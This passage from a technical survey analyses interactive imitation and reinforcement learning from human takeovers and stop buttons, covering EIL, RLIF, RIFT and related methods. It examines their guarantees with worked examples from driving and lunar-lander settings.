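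Minimising the number of violated constraints directly is a hard optimisation problem, so EIL penalises the size of each violation instead. A good action with a cost above $B$ adds a loss of $\max(0,c_\theta-B)$, and a bad action with a cost below $B$ adds $\max(0,B-c_\theta)$. The learner retrains on all the data after each round, and DAgger's no-regret argument carries over. If $\ell$ is the loss that the learner minimises, then for some $\theta$ in the sequence

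$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\ell(s,a,\theta)\big]\ \le\ \varepsilon_N+\gamma_N$$

As before, $\varepsilon_N$ is the loss of the best fixed parameters and $\gamma_N$ is the average regret. The bound holds for many choices of $\ell$ and covers both a learner that receives only warnings, for example from a stop button, and one that also receives corrections. Spencer and colleagues also point out that corrections alone don't teach the learner to avoid situations that need correcting, which is the weakness of HG-DAgger seen earlier in the sloping road example.

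This bounds a training loss, and showing that the learner drives well needs further argument. With the losses as written, setting $c_\theta=B$ for every state and action makes every loss zero, although the learner has learned nothing. Adding a margin solves this problem. With $\max(0,1+c_\theta-B)$ for good actions and $\max(0,1+B-c_\theta)$ for bad ones, the loss is at least the number of actions the learner misjudges.

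But a learner can also judge its own actions correctly and still act badly. Suppose it gives both actions on the shoulder a cost far above $B$ and then coasts. The supervisor stops it every time, just as its costs predict, so its loss is zero. It would learn from corrections that steering is better, but not from a stop button. With a stop button alone, the guarantee also requires that at least one action in every state the learner reaches has a cost of $B$ or less. Since the learner takes the lowest-cost action, every bad action it takes then counts as a misjudgement, and it spends at most a share $\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N$ of its time outside $G$.

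Spencer and colleagues had one person teach the model car to take a sharp right turn. With EIL, the car stopped colliding after 311 steps of human control. Cloning had not produced a collision-free policy after 1,680 steps of demonstration. HG-DAgger needed only 223 steps of human control, but its final policy weaved and was about 60% jerkier than EIL's. It probably weaved because corrections are mostly abrupt recoveries, and a learner trained on little else also drives abruptly. EIL also learns from the stretches without intervention, which add examples of smooth driving. Spencer and colleagues expect EIL to work when the supervisor is consistent, and left inconsistent supervisors for later work.

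### Takeovers as a reward

Luo and colleagues replace the threshold and the fixed window with a reward, and leave the rest to reinforcement learning. RLIF, short for reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, repeats the following steps:

1. The learner drives. The supervisor may take over for a few steps and hand back control, as often as they like.
2. If the supervisor takes over at step $t$, the transition from step $t-1$ to step $t$ gets a reward of $-1$. Every other transition gets 0, including those where the supervisor is driving.
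3. All transitions go into one growing dataset, which can start with a small number of demonstrations.
4. An *off-policy* algorithm, which can learn from actions that another policy chose, trains the learner on the whole dataset.

An action $k$ steps before the penalised one carries a discounted penalty of $-\gamma^k$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this is about $-0.61$ fifty steps earlier, so the discount serves the same purpose as EIL's window. With the safety driver who brakes at the last moment, approaching fast leads to a penalty, but slowing down early does not. The braking earns 0, the same as any undisturbed driving, so the reward does not favour copying it.

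The theoretical analysis instead gives a reward of 1 for each step without a takeover and 0 for each step with one. This only adds a constant to the reward, so the best policies don't change. The analysis also assigns the reward to the action that the gate evaluates, while the algorithm penalises the step before the takeover. These are the same step if the supervisor reacts one step after a bad action.

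We say that the gate *flags* an action when the supervisor ought to intervene, whether or not they do. The gate that Luo and colleagues describe flags the learner's action when the supervisor's action has a reference value more than $\delta$ higher.

The expected reward is $q$ for an unflagged action and $1-q$ for a flagged action. If $q$ is above one half and some policy can avoid flags altogether, a learner that maximises its total reward avoids them in every state it visits.

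The theorem assumes that both $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_{\text{sup}}$ are among the policies that maximise this intervention reward. In other words, the gate has no objection to the supervisor's own driving. Then any learner $\pi$ that maximises the intervention reward satisfies

$$V^*-V^{\pi}\ \le\ \min\big\{V^*-V^{\pi_{\text{ref}}},\;V^*-V^{\pi_{\text{sup}}}\big\}+\frac{\delta\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

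Here $\varepsilon$ is the larger of the learner's two rates of disagreement, with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and with $\pi_{\text{sup}}$, in the states the learner visits. Let $\gamma=0.99$, so that perfect driving is worth 100. If the reference policy is worth 98, the supervisor 95, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.4$, the gap is at most $2+2=4$.

A corollary gives the matching bound for DAgger, in which the supervisor's own gap replaces the minimum:

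$$V^*-V^{\pi}\ \le\ V^*-V^{\pi_{\text{sup}}}+\frac{\delta\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With the same numbers, this is $5+2=7$. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger.

### Checking the theorem

The proof uses a different gate from the one above. Its gate flags an action that is more than $\delta$ worse than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$'s action by the reference standard, or more than $\delta$ worse than $\pi_{\text{sup}}$'s action by the supervisor's own standard.

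With the gate as Luo and colleagues describe it, the theorem's bound can fail. On the sloping road with $\gamma=0.9$, take a supervisor $\pi_{\text{sup}}$ that always coasts, a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that always steers, and $\delta=0.5$. Under this gate, a learner that always coasts never gets a flag, because the supervisor would also coast. Neither $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ nor $\pi_{\text{sup}}$ gets a flag either, so the assumption holds. Since the reference policy is optimal, the theorem would put the gap at no more than $0.5/0.1=5$, but the actual gap is 9. With the proof's gate, the supervisor's coasting gets flags, so the assumption fails and the theorem does not apply.

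The proof's additional bound on the absolute difference $|V^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-V^{\pi}|$ can't be right, because the gate flags actions that are worse than the standard but not ones that are better. If the reference policy and the supervisor both always coast and the learner always steers, the learner gets no flags and the difference is 9, although the bound is again 5.

The theorem needs only a one-sided bound on the difference, which follows from the performance difference lemma. By the reference standard, the learner loses nothing where it agrees with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and at most $\delta$ where it disagrees without a flag. Its average loss is therefore at most $\delta\varepsilon$, and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives the slack term. The same argument works for $\pi_{\text{sup}}$, so the theorem is correct for the gate in the proof. The two-sided claim would also have been undesirable if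 true, because it would have prevented a learner from becoming much better than its supervisor.

The comparison with DAgger is weaker than it looks because the policy in the DAgger corollary still maximises the intervention reward, with the supervisor as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, rather than copying labels. A learner that copies labels may disagree with the supervisor on exactly the most harmful actions, and each disagreement can then reduce the return by as much as the recoverability $u$ instead of $\delta$. A smaller upper bound also doesn't prove that the actual gap is smaller.

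Even if we accept the two bounds as a fair comparison, the assumption about $\pi_{\text{sup}}$ keeps them close together. By assumption, $\pi_{\text{sup}}$ maximises the intervention reward, so the theorem applies to it as well. Putting $\pi_{\text{sup}}$ in place of the learner gives

$$V^*-V^{\pi_{\text{sup}}}\ \le\ V^*-V^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\frac{\delta\varepsilon_{\text{sup}}}{1-\gamma}
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
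V^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-V^{\pi_{\text{sup}}}\ \le\ \frac{\delta\varepsilon_{\text{sup}}}{1-\gamma}\ \le\ \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{sup}}$ is the share of its own time that $\pi_{\text{sup}}$ disagrees with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The RLIF bound can improve on the DAgger bound by at most $V^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-V^{\pi_{\text{sup}}}$. The proved advantage is therefore never larger than $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is what the slack term itself can amount to.

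With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.05$, the limit is 5. If the reference policy has value 100, the theorem can cover a supervisor with value 95 but not one with value 40. Weak supervisors are the main reason to learn from warnings, and Luo and colleagues' experiments include supervisors far weaker than this limit allows, so the theorem does not explain those results.

### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the corrections

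A different gate gives a more useful result. Suppose that the gate compares the learner's action with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$'s own action. Acting as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does is worth $V^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s)$ by the reference standard, so the gate flags the learner when

$$V^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s)>Q_{\text{ref}}(s,\pi(s))+\delta$$

If a learner gets no flags in the states it visits, its advantage by the reference standard is at least $-\delta$ in each of them. By the performance difference lemma,

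$$V^{\pi}-V^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\big[Q_{\text{ref}}(s,\pi(s))-V^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s)\big]\ \ge\ -\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

This argument does not use the supervisor's corrections $\pi_{\text{sup}}$, so it holds even if the gate flags them constantly. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.05$, the learner loses at most 5 relative to the reference policy, on a scale of 100. If the reference policy has value 95 and the supervisor's driving has value 40, a learner that gets no flags has value at least 90. No bound for copying this supervisor's labels guarantees more than 40, with a partial exception for random errors that average out.

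The derivation requires that the learner can find a policy that triggers no flags. Such a policy exists, because $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ loses nothing relative to itself, but the learner must also be able to represent one. The main results in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* also assume that an intervention-free policy exists.

The choice of gate decides what a learner without flags can count on:

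| The gate flags an action that loses more than $\delta$ against | Value of a learner without flags is at least |
|---|---|
| $\pi_{\text{sup}}$'s action, by the reference standard | $V^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-\dfrac{\delta+L_{\text{sup}}}{1-\gamma}$ |
| $\pi_{\text{ref}}$'s action by the reference standard, or $\pi_{\text{sup}}$'s action by the supervisor's standard | $\max\{V^{\pi_{\text{ref}}},V^{\pi_{\text{sup}}}\}-\dfrac{\delta\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$ |
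| $\pi_{\text{ref}}$'s action, by the reference standard | $V^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-\dfrac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$ |

$L_{\text{sup}}$ is the average loss that the supervisor's actions would incur against $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the states the learner visits. It appears because the learner's loss against $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the supervisor's loss against $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ plus the learner's loss against the supervisor. For the coasting supervisor and learner, $L_{\text{sup}}$ is 0.9, which accounts for the gap of 9.

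The gate with $L_{\text{sup}}$ describes a supervisor who intervenes only when they could do better themselves. This is sensible if the goal is to help the car right now, but a supervisor who knows they steer poorly may then watch bad driving without intervening, and the learner gets no warning. A stop button could avoid this conflict, at least where stopping is safe, because the supervisor can use it to object without having to drive.

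The guarantee also requires a supervisor who notices small losses. With a tolerance of 0.05 on a scale of 100, the supervisor must notice a single action that lowers the total reward by one part in 2,000. If the supervisor misses losses smaller than 1, the reward for one perfect step, the bound on the loss rises to 100 and is useless. It becomes useful again if the learner rarely departs from the reference policy. With $\delta=1$ but disagreement on only 5% of steps, the loss is at most 5.

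The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. Luo and colleagues use a one-state example to show that their own bound is tight, and the example also works here once a sign error is corrected. Its two actions give rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference policy always picks the one that gives 1. A learner that picks this action 95% of the time loses an average of 0.05 per step. If the gate tests the policy's average, it raises no flag, and the learner loses exactly 5 over the effective horizon of 100 steps.

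A more tolerant supervisor leaves more policies unflagged, and, as one would expect, the spread of these policies grows with $\delta$. Luo and colleagues' proof shows this, although they state the opposite in an appendix. On the sloping road with a steering reference policy and $\gamma=0.9$, a tolerance of 0.5 forces the learner to steer in the centre. A tolerance of 1 also lets it zigzag as before, for about half the value, and the intervention reward does not favour either policy.

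### How many steps it takes

So far the learner has maximised the intervention reward exactly. Luo and colleagues also bound how much data it needs to come within $\alpha$ of the maximum. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of steps is

$$\frac{S\,C}{(1-\gamma)^3\alpha^2},\qquad C=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\text{sup}}}(s,a)}$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $d(s,a)$ is the occupancy of a state and action together. The *concentrability coefficient* $C$ measures how well the supervisor's driving covers what the best policy does. If the best policy spends 10% of its time steering on some bend and the supervisor spends only 2%, $C$ is at least 5. If the supervisor never does it at all, $C$ is infinite.

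So the quality of the corrections, which does not appear in the one-sided guarantee, does affect how much data the learner needs. The coasting supervisor never steers in the centre, so their takeovers give the learner no experience of steering there. The learner may still find that action through its own exploration, and a lemma in the same appendix allows for this by letting good coverage in other data make up for the supervisor's poor coverage.

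$q$ is the probability that the gate responds correctly, but the proof also uses it as the supervisor's share of the dataset. Once the learner no longer gets flags, the supervisor takes over only on false alarms. For $q=0.95$ and takeovers that last one step, the supervisor then supplies 5% of the data, so the factor that multiplies $C$ is about 20 instead of the 1.05 in the proof. Takeovers also begin in states the learner has reached, so even the supervisor's part of the data does not follow $d^{\pi_{\text{sup}}}$.

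A further gap is that $\alpha$ measures lost intervention reward, not lost task reward. The gate that compares the learner with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ allows a conversion. If the gate is perfectly reliable, a policy within $\alpha$ of the maximum takes flagged actions for at most a share $(1-\gamma)\alpha$ of its discounted time. Let $u_{\text{ref}}$ be the most that one action can lose by the reference standard. Unflagged actions lose at most $\delta$ and flagged ones at most $u_{\text{ref}}$, so the performance difference lemma gives

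$$V^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-V^{\pi}\ \le\ \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}+u_{\text{ref}}\,\alpha$$

An unreliable gate divides the last term by $2q-1$.

Recoverability is as important for warnings as it was for labels. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.05$, $C=5$ and there are 100 states. If mistakes are easy to repair and $u_{\text{ref}}=2$, then $\alpha=1$ keeps the loss below 7, and the formula gives 500 million steps, or about a year and a half of driving at ten steps per second. On a road with a ditch, one action can lose up to 99, so keeping the same total loss requires $\alpha\approx0.02$ and about 2,500 times as much data.

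These are worst-case figures for a method that treats every state separately. Luo and colleagues' robot learned to fit a peg into a hole in about 20 minutes, so the formula is a poor guide to how long training takes in practice. The formula is more useful for showing what makes the problem harder.

### Getting more from each warning

A warning would be more useful if the learner could also apply it to states it hasn't reached yet. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) does this by predicting where the car would go if the supervisor didn't take over. The supervisor watches the predicted path for the next second and takes over if it leads to trouble. The learner then records that the supervisor's action is better than its own in the current state and in the next $L$ predicted states, as if both would have kept choosing the same actions.

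This is a guess, and it gets worse with distance. Steering left may be right as the car approaches an obstacle and wrong once it is past. Cai and colleagues' theorem contains this trade-off. Leaving out constants, and under bounds on the action values and log-probabilities,

$$V^{\pi_{\text{sup}}}-V^{\pi}=O\Big(\sqrt{e_{\text{fit}}+e_{\text{pairs}}}+e_{\text{states}}\Big)$$

Here $e_{\text{fit}}$ measures how much worse the learner fits the recorded preferences than the supervisor's own policy would. $e_{\text{pairs}}$ measures how far the recorded pairs of actions are from what the supervisor and learner would do in the predicted states, and $e_{\text{states}}$ measures the mismatch between the states in the preference data and the states the learner visits. A larger $L$ covers more of the states ahead but makes the recorded pairs less accurate. In a driving simulator, $L=4$ worked best.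 With a human supervisor, the learner completed 76% of test drives after 10,000 training steps, of which the human drove 2,900. The best competing method completed 46%.

Cai and colleagues compare the learner's policy with the supervisor's, and assume that the supervisor always knows and demonstrates the optimal correction. Their theorem therefore shows that the learner can catch up with the supervisor faster, but doesn't guarantee that it will do better than the supervisor.

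Cai and colleagues also tested how much a warning helps without a good correction. With a well-trained program as the supervisor, the full method completed 81% of test drives. When they replaced the supervisor's actions in the preference pairs with random ones, so that the pairs contained little more than "not that action", it completed 45%. Copying the corrections without any preference pairs gave 42%. For this learner and this nearly optimal supervisor, most of the benefit of the pairs depended on having a good correction to go with the warning. RLIF uses warnings differently, through trial and error over many steps, and the argument for it relies on cases where the supervisor's corrections are poor.

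## How much the absence of intervention tells the learner

The guarantee for a learner that triggers no interventions depends on the supervisor intervening even when losses are small. Many supervisors intervene only to prevent danger. They may let a car drive at walking pace on an empty road, and a learner trained only on the timing of interventions then gets no signal to drive faster.

*Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives an example in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down on a pad. In one test the supervisor can only press a stop button, and does so when the craft descends too fast. An expert pilot never descends that fast, so these stops are correct, but the supervisor doesn't flag other mistakes. A learner trained on RLIF's reward avoided the stops by staying away from the ground.

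### The policies with the fewest interventions

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, the later version of the same paper, describes each policy by its occupancy $d(s,a)$ over states and actions. Occupancies have to balance. The time a policy spends in a state equals the time that starts there plus the time that flows in from other states:

$$\sum_a d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a'),\qquad d(s,a)\ge 0$$

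Here $p_0$ gives the starting probabilities and $P$ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another. All these conditions are linear and the entries of $d$ add up to 1, so with finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancies form a *polytope*, a solid with flat sides and usually many dimensions. Its corners are the occupancies of deterministic policies.

If the gate fires with probability $\phi(s,a)$, the intervention rate is

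$$I(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\phi(s,a)\,d^{\pi}(s,a)$$

which is linear in $d$, as is the task reward. A linear function on a polytope reaches its minimum either at a single corner or along a whole edge, side or higher-dimensional *face*. So the policies with the fewest interventions form a face. Avoiding interventions takes the learner to this face but doesn't tell it where on the face to go.

Pronovost and colleagues measure the *informativeness* of a gate by the largest difference in task reward within the face $F$:

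$$\max_{\pi\in F}V^{\pi}-\min_{\pi\in F}V^{\pi}$$

A small number means an informative gate. At zero, every policy that minimises interventions is equally good at the task.

Suppose a lander has only three plans: landing, worth 100; hovering, worth 0; and crashing, worth $-100$. The supervisor stops only crashes. Mixtures of the three plans form a triangle, and the face where no stops occur is the edge between landing and hovering. The informativeness is $100-0=100$, so a learner that triggers no stops may still be hovering and earning 0. If the supervisor also stopped hovering, the face would shrink to the landing corner and the informativeness would be 0.

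In the sloping road example, a gate that triggers only when the learner coasts on the shoulder leaves a face that runs from the policy that always steers to the one that zigzags. The number is therefore $10-5.26=4.74$.

A gate can be uninformative even if it judges every action by its true long-run value. Suppose landing gives a reward of 100 and $\gamma=0.99$. Waiting one step before landing lowers the value from 100 to 99, so a supervisor with a tolerance of 1 does not intervene. Each later step of waiting also lowers the value by 1 compared with landing at that point, so the supervisor never intervenes. A craft that waits forever loses all 100, which equals the bound $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ from the analysis of warnings.

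Real supervisors may be more informative than this. Teegavarapu and colleagues saw people react to stalled progress, and those people would probably stop a hovering lander too.

### Choosing among policies that avoid interventions

If interventions leave the choice open, something else has to settle it. Pronovost and colleagues use a *prior policy* $\pi_0$, the policy the robot already had when supervision began. It might come from cloning demonstrations or from training in a simulator. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), penalises both interventions and departures from the prior. Up to a constant factor, it maximises

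$$-I(\pi)-\omega D(\pi),\qquad D(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}\Big]$$

$D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the learner acts exactly like the prior and large if it often takes actions the prior almost never does. The weight $\omega$ sets the balance.

Their main theorem concerns what happens once avoiding interventions takes priority. RIFT then picks the policy on the face that is best by the reward the prior implicitly optimises, which amounts to the policy closest to the prior. To see why, let $\pi_F$ be that closest policy and $\hat\pi$ the policy that RIFT finds. Since $\hat\pi$ maximises the objective, it scores at least as well as $\pi_F$, so

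$$I(\hat\pi)-I_{\min}\ \le\ \omega\,\big(D(\pi_F)-D(\hat\pi)\big)$$

The left side can't be negative, so $\hat\pi$ is never farther from the prior than $\pi_F$ is. As $\omega$ shrinks, the right side goes to zero and the intervention rate falls to its minimum. In the limit, $\hat\pi$ is on the face and no farther from the prior than $\pi_F$. This requires the prior to give every action some probability, since otherwise $D(\pi_F)$ can be infinite.

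RLIF has no prior term, but the reinforcement learning algorithm that Pronovost and colleagues use for both methods adds a small bonus for *entropy*, the randomness of the learner's actions, to encourage exploration. They show as a corollary that RLIF, after satisfying the same constraint on interventions, maximises entropy with a task reward of zero. This means that the most random policy scores highest among those that avoid interventions.

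In the lander example, treat the choice of plan as a single decision and let the prior land half the time.

| | Task reward | Prior | RLIF | RIFT with small $\omega$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 100 | 50% | 50% | 83% |
| Hover | 0 | 10% | 50% | 17% |
| Crash (stopped) | $-100$ | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected reward | | 10 | 50 | 83 |

RIFT multiplies the prior's probability of crashing by $e^{-1/\omega}$ and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one, so landing stays five times as likely as hovering. With $\omega=1$, 20% of flights still crash. With $\omega=100$, almost 40% do, about the same as before training.

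RIFT can do worse than RLIF if its prior hovers a lot. With a prior that lands 10% of the time, hovers 50% and crashes 40%, RIFT ends up landing on only 17% of flights, for an expected reward of 17. RLIF, which uses no prior, still gets 50. Neither method learns from the supervisor that landing is better than hovering, so RIFT's result depends on its prior.

### Fewer interventions and more reward

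RIFT also comes with a guarantee that doesn't require a small $\omega$. The prior is one of the policies that RIFT could have chosen, and its distance from itself is zero. Comparing the two gives

$$I(\hat\pi)\ \le\ I(\pi_0)-\omega D(\hat\pi)$$

A lemma in the paper shows that the learner triggers fewer interventions than the prior unless it stays identical to the prior. The lemma holds for any gate that depends only on the current state and action, even a random or adversarial one, so it can't guarantee any gain in task reward.

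Reward can fall even if the supervisor never stops a good landing. Suppose the supervisor stops hard landings instead of crashes, and a hard landing is still worth 50. The prior that lands well 10% of the time, hovers 50% and lands hard 40% earns $10+20=30$. RIFT removes the hard landings, which reduces interventions from 40% to zero but also lowers the reward to 17.

What would rule this out is an assumption that links interventions to the task. Let $Q_R(s,a)$ be RIFT's own long-run value of an action, which counts future interventions and future departures from the prior. RIFT's policy is then

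$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{Q_R(s,a)/\omega}$$

If, in every state, an action with a higher $Q_R$ never has a lower task value $Q^{\pi_0}$, then shifting probability towards actions with a high $Q_R$ can't lower the average task value in any state. By the performance difference lemma, $V^{\hat\pi}\ge V^{\pi_0}$. The crash example meets this assumption, but the hard-landing example doesn't, because hovering has a better intervention record but a lower task value. This is a strong assumption because it must hold for long-run values, not just for the action the supervisor sees.

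Pronovost and colleagues give two other conditions. If the intervention penalty happens to equal the difference between the reward that the best policy implicitly optimises and the one the prior does, RIFT recovers the best policy $\pi^*$ exactly. Nobody can expect this of a stop button, which produces only a yes or a no. Their weaker condition concerns the divergence between the best policy and the learner, averaged over states the best policy visits:

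$$\Psi(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi^*}}\Big[\sum_a\pi^*(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\Big]$$

They show that a small intervention penalty lowers $\Psi$ if

$$\sum_{s,a}\phi(s,a)\big(d^{\pi_0}(s,a)-d^{\pi^*}(s,a)\big)>0$$

The two parts of this sum are intervention rates, so the condition requires the prior to trigger more interventions than the best policy would. Most sensible supervisors meet it, including one who only stops fast descents. But the result covers only a small step away from the prior, and $\Psi$ isn't the task reward. In the hard-landing example, $\Psi$ improves from $-\log 0.1\approx2.30$ to $-\log 0.167\approx1.79$ because good landings become more common, while the reward drops from 30 to 17.

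### How RIFT performed

Pronovost and colleagues tested RIFT on Lunar Lander and two simulated robots, the running Half Cheetah and the walking Bipedal Walker. The supervisor was a program with a near-optimal policy. It pressed the stop button if the learner's action was worth less than its own by more than a threshold, which they set to 1, 3 or 5 for the lander. With the lander's $\gamma$ of 0.99, a threshold of 1 allows a total discounted loss of up to 100, and a successful flight needs a score of 200. So in theory, even the strictest threshold tested on the lander doesn't guarantee a successful flight.

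The lander's prior succeeded about half the time. RIFT outperformed RLIF with every gate, by the most with the least informative ones. In separate tests, before noise was added to the gate, RIFT landed on 99% of flights and RLIF on 66%. RLIF's figure has a margin of error of 18 points because its training runs varied widely. On Half Cheetah, RLIF learned to bounce up and down while creeping forward.

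The results were similar when simple rules replaced the value threshold. Both methods learned to avoid interventions, but RIFT landed while RLIF mostly stayed in the air. When the rule forbade only sideways drift, some of RIFT's flights crashed. When it also forbade descent speeds that the expert used, RIFT descended more slowly than in any demonstration and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. This last case is outside the theory, which assumes that the expert triggers no interventions.

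False alarms in the gate did more harm than missed interventions. If the supervisor misses a share $p$ of interventions, the average penalty only weakens from $-1$ to $-(1-p)$. RIFT still landed on 95% of flights when the supervisor missed 99% of the steps that called for a stop, compared with 20% for RLIF. A false alarm ends the flight, so the learner never sees what would have come next. RIFT succeeded 91% of the time with false alarms on 90% of otherwise good flights, but only 61% of the time, about the same as RLIF, with false alarms on 99%.

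The failures support the explanation in terms of the prior. Pronovost and colleagues trained one prior on the intervention reward until it also succeeded about half the time. Fine-tuning from this prior gave no meaningful advantage over RLIF, because the prior added no information to the interventions. A random prior performed worse than no prior. The best $\omega$ was larger for less informative gates, though any value within a factor of ten of the best usually performed nearly as well.

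The size of the advantage may be somewhat overstated. The useful priors were clones of the same near-optimal policy that operated the stop button, so they probably supplied just the information the gate left out. A prior that behaves differently from that policy may help less. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, RLIF also had the supervisor's corrections in its dataset, which a stop button doesn't provide.

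When a stop ends an episode, standard software assigns zero value to everything after it. Pronovost and colleagues found that this alone made the learner prioritize avoiding stops over everything else, even with the intervention penalty set to zero, and its success rate collapsed. They fixed this by ending the episode but still counting the estimated value of the next state, so that the training target is $-1+\gamma V(s')$ instead of $-1$.

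### When the learner can also see the task reward

A learner has reason to hover only if it can't see the reward for landing. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019), an earlier analysis of stop buttons, assumes that the learner sees the task reward. Interventions then serve instead to reduce how much of the world the learner has to explore.

In their model, the supervisor stops the learner whenever it leaves a set of states $\hat S$, and a stopped episode earns no further reward. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, this is the heaviest penalty available. If $\hat S$ contains every state the supervisor's own policy visits, that policy never triggers a stop and keeps its full value. The best policy under this rule is therefore at least as good as the supervisor's.

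A smaller set speeds up learning but may exclude useful states. Let $h(s)$ be the probability that the supervisor's policy visits state $s$ at some point in an episode of $H$ steps, and let $\hat\pi^*$ be the best policy with the stops in force. Then

$$V^{\pi_{\text{sup}}}-V^{\hat\pi^*}\ \le\ H\sum_{s\notin\hat S}h(s)$$

The sum of the excluded visit probabilities is at least the probability that the supervisor's policy would ever leave $\hat S$, and leaving loses at most the whole episode's reward, which is at most $H$. With $H=50$ and excluded visit probabilities that add up to 0.01, the loss is at most 0.5. The learner incurs this loss in every episode, however long it trains.

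In return, the learner incurs less regret while it learns. A standard bound that Ainsworth and colleagues cite for $T$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, is of order $\sqrt{HSAT}+H^2S^2A$. Halving the number of states cuts the first term by 29% and the second by 75%, so stops help most early in training. The total regret against the supervisor is the learning regret plus the fixed loss per episode. This sum is valid only if the fixed loss uses the value of $\hat\pi^*$ with the stops in force, whereas the published formula uses the value without them. The proof of the bound above also covers the version with stops.

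A program can also learn $\hat S$ from recordings, by estimating how often the supervisor visits each state and excluding the rarest ones. If the estimated visit probabilities outside the set add up to at most $\xi$, then with $n$ recordings the loss is at most $(\xi+\epsilon)H$ with probability at least

$$1-S\,e^{-2\epsilon^2n/S^2}$$

For 100 states, $\epsilon=0.05$ and 95% confidence, the bound requires about 15 million recordings. It is extremely pessimistic, since Ainsworth and colleagues needed about 10 in a grid world with slippery ice. Removing half the states there made learning much faster with little loss in the final policy, and the results held even with rather poor supervisors. On Half Cheetah, the stops improved the final policy as well, because they prevented learners from flipping onto their backs and scooting along, a habit many otherwise got stuck in.

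Ainsworth and colleagues noticed a problem similar to hovering. The supervisor's policy begins at the starting state, so $\hat S$ includes that state and the learner can stay there forever without being stopped. They propose a separate set for each time step, so that the learner is stopped if it stays after the supervisor would have moved on. This needs up to $H$ times as much memory. A rule that uses less memory stops the learner if it visits a state more often than the supervisor did. In the geometric picture, both rules make the gate more informative by removing idle policies from the face.

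How much a single quiet step can tell the learner depends on how likely a stop was. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, work this out for a supervisor who adds up hidden costs and ends the episode with probability

$$p_h=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(c_1+\dots+c_h-b)}}$$

where $c_t$ is the cost of the action at step $t$ and $b$ sets the supervisor's patience. Every step without a stop counts as an observation. After $n$ visits to a state and action at a given time step, the error in its estimated cost is, up to logarithms, at most of order

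$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,SAHL^3}{n}},\qquad \kappa=\max\frac{1}{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

where $L$ limits the overall size of the costs. If stops always have a probability near one half, $\kappa$ is about 4. If the probability can be as low as one in a thousand, $\kappa$ is about 1,000, and the same accuracy takes 250 times as many visits. The same thing happens when a stop is almost certain, because one more mistake then hardly changes the probability.

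Tennenholtz and colleagues tested a practical version in a driving game that rewarded overtaking, where the passenger secretly disliked collecting coins. An agent that learned what the passenger disliked earned an average reward of 8.7, compared with 5.9 for one that applied a fixed penalty to each stop and 5.3 for one that ignored the stops. When the passenger was modeled on 512 stops by five real people, the advantage over a fixed penalty was smaller, 8.3 to 7.4, and within the variation between runs.

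Recent robotics work also combines the two signals. *Res-HIL* (2026) trains robot hands with a reward for completing the task and a penalty on the steps just before a takeover, which grows as the takeover approaches. It keeps the penalty small enough that the reward for success dominates, so a hand that only avoids takeovers earns less than one that completes the task.

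## The supervisor as a guard: bounds on unsafe actions during training

A takeover prevents an immediate crash, in addition to any label or warning it gives the learner. On a real road, preventing the crash may matter more than anything the learner later gets from the takeover. A supervisor who mainly blocks harmful actions while the learner explores has to be safe but doesn't have to be good at the task. The protection starts in the first minute of training, when the learner is at its worst.

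Guarantees of this kind bound the number of unsafe steps. Let $I(s,a)$ be 1 if action $a$ leads from state $s$ to an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, and discount failures in the same way as rewards:

$$\bar V^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t I(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a car that fails at every step has $\bar V=100$, and one that fails once in 1,000 steps has $\bar V=0.1$.

### Blocking what the supervisor would rarely do

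Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, present EGPO, in which the supervisor is a program that can report how likely it is to take any given action. The gate accepts the learner's action $a$ if

$$\pi_{\text{sup}}(a\mid s)\ge\eta$$

and otherwise the supervisor acts instead. They assume that in every state, the supervisor's next action is unsafe with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Their theorem is

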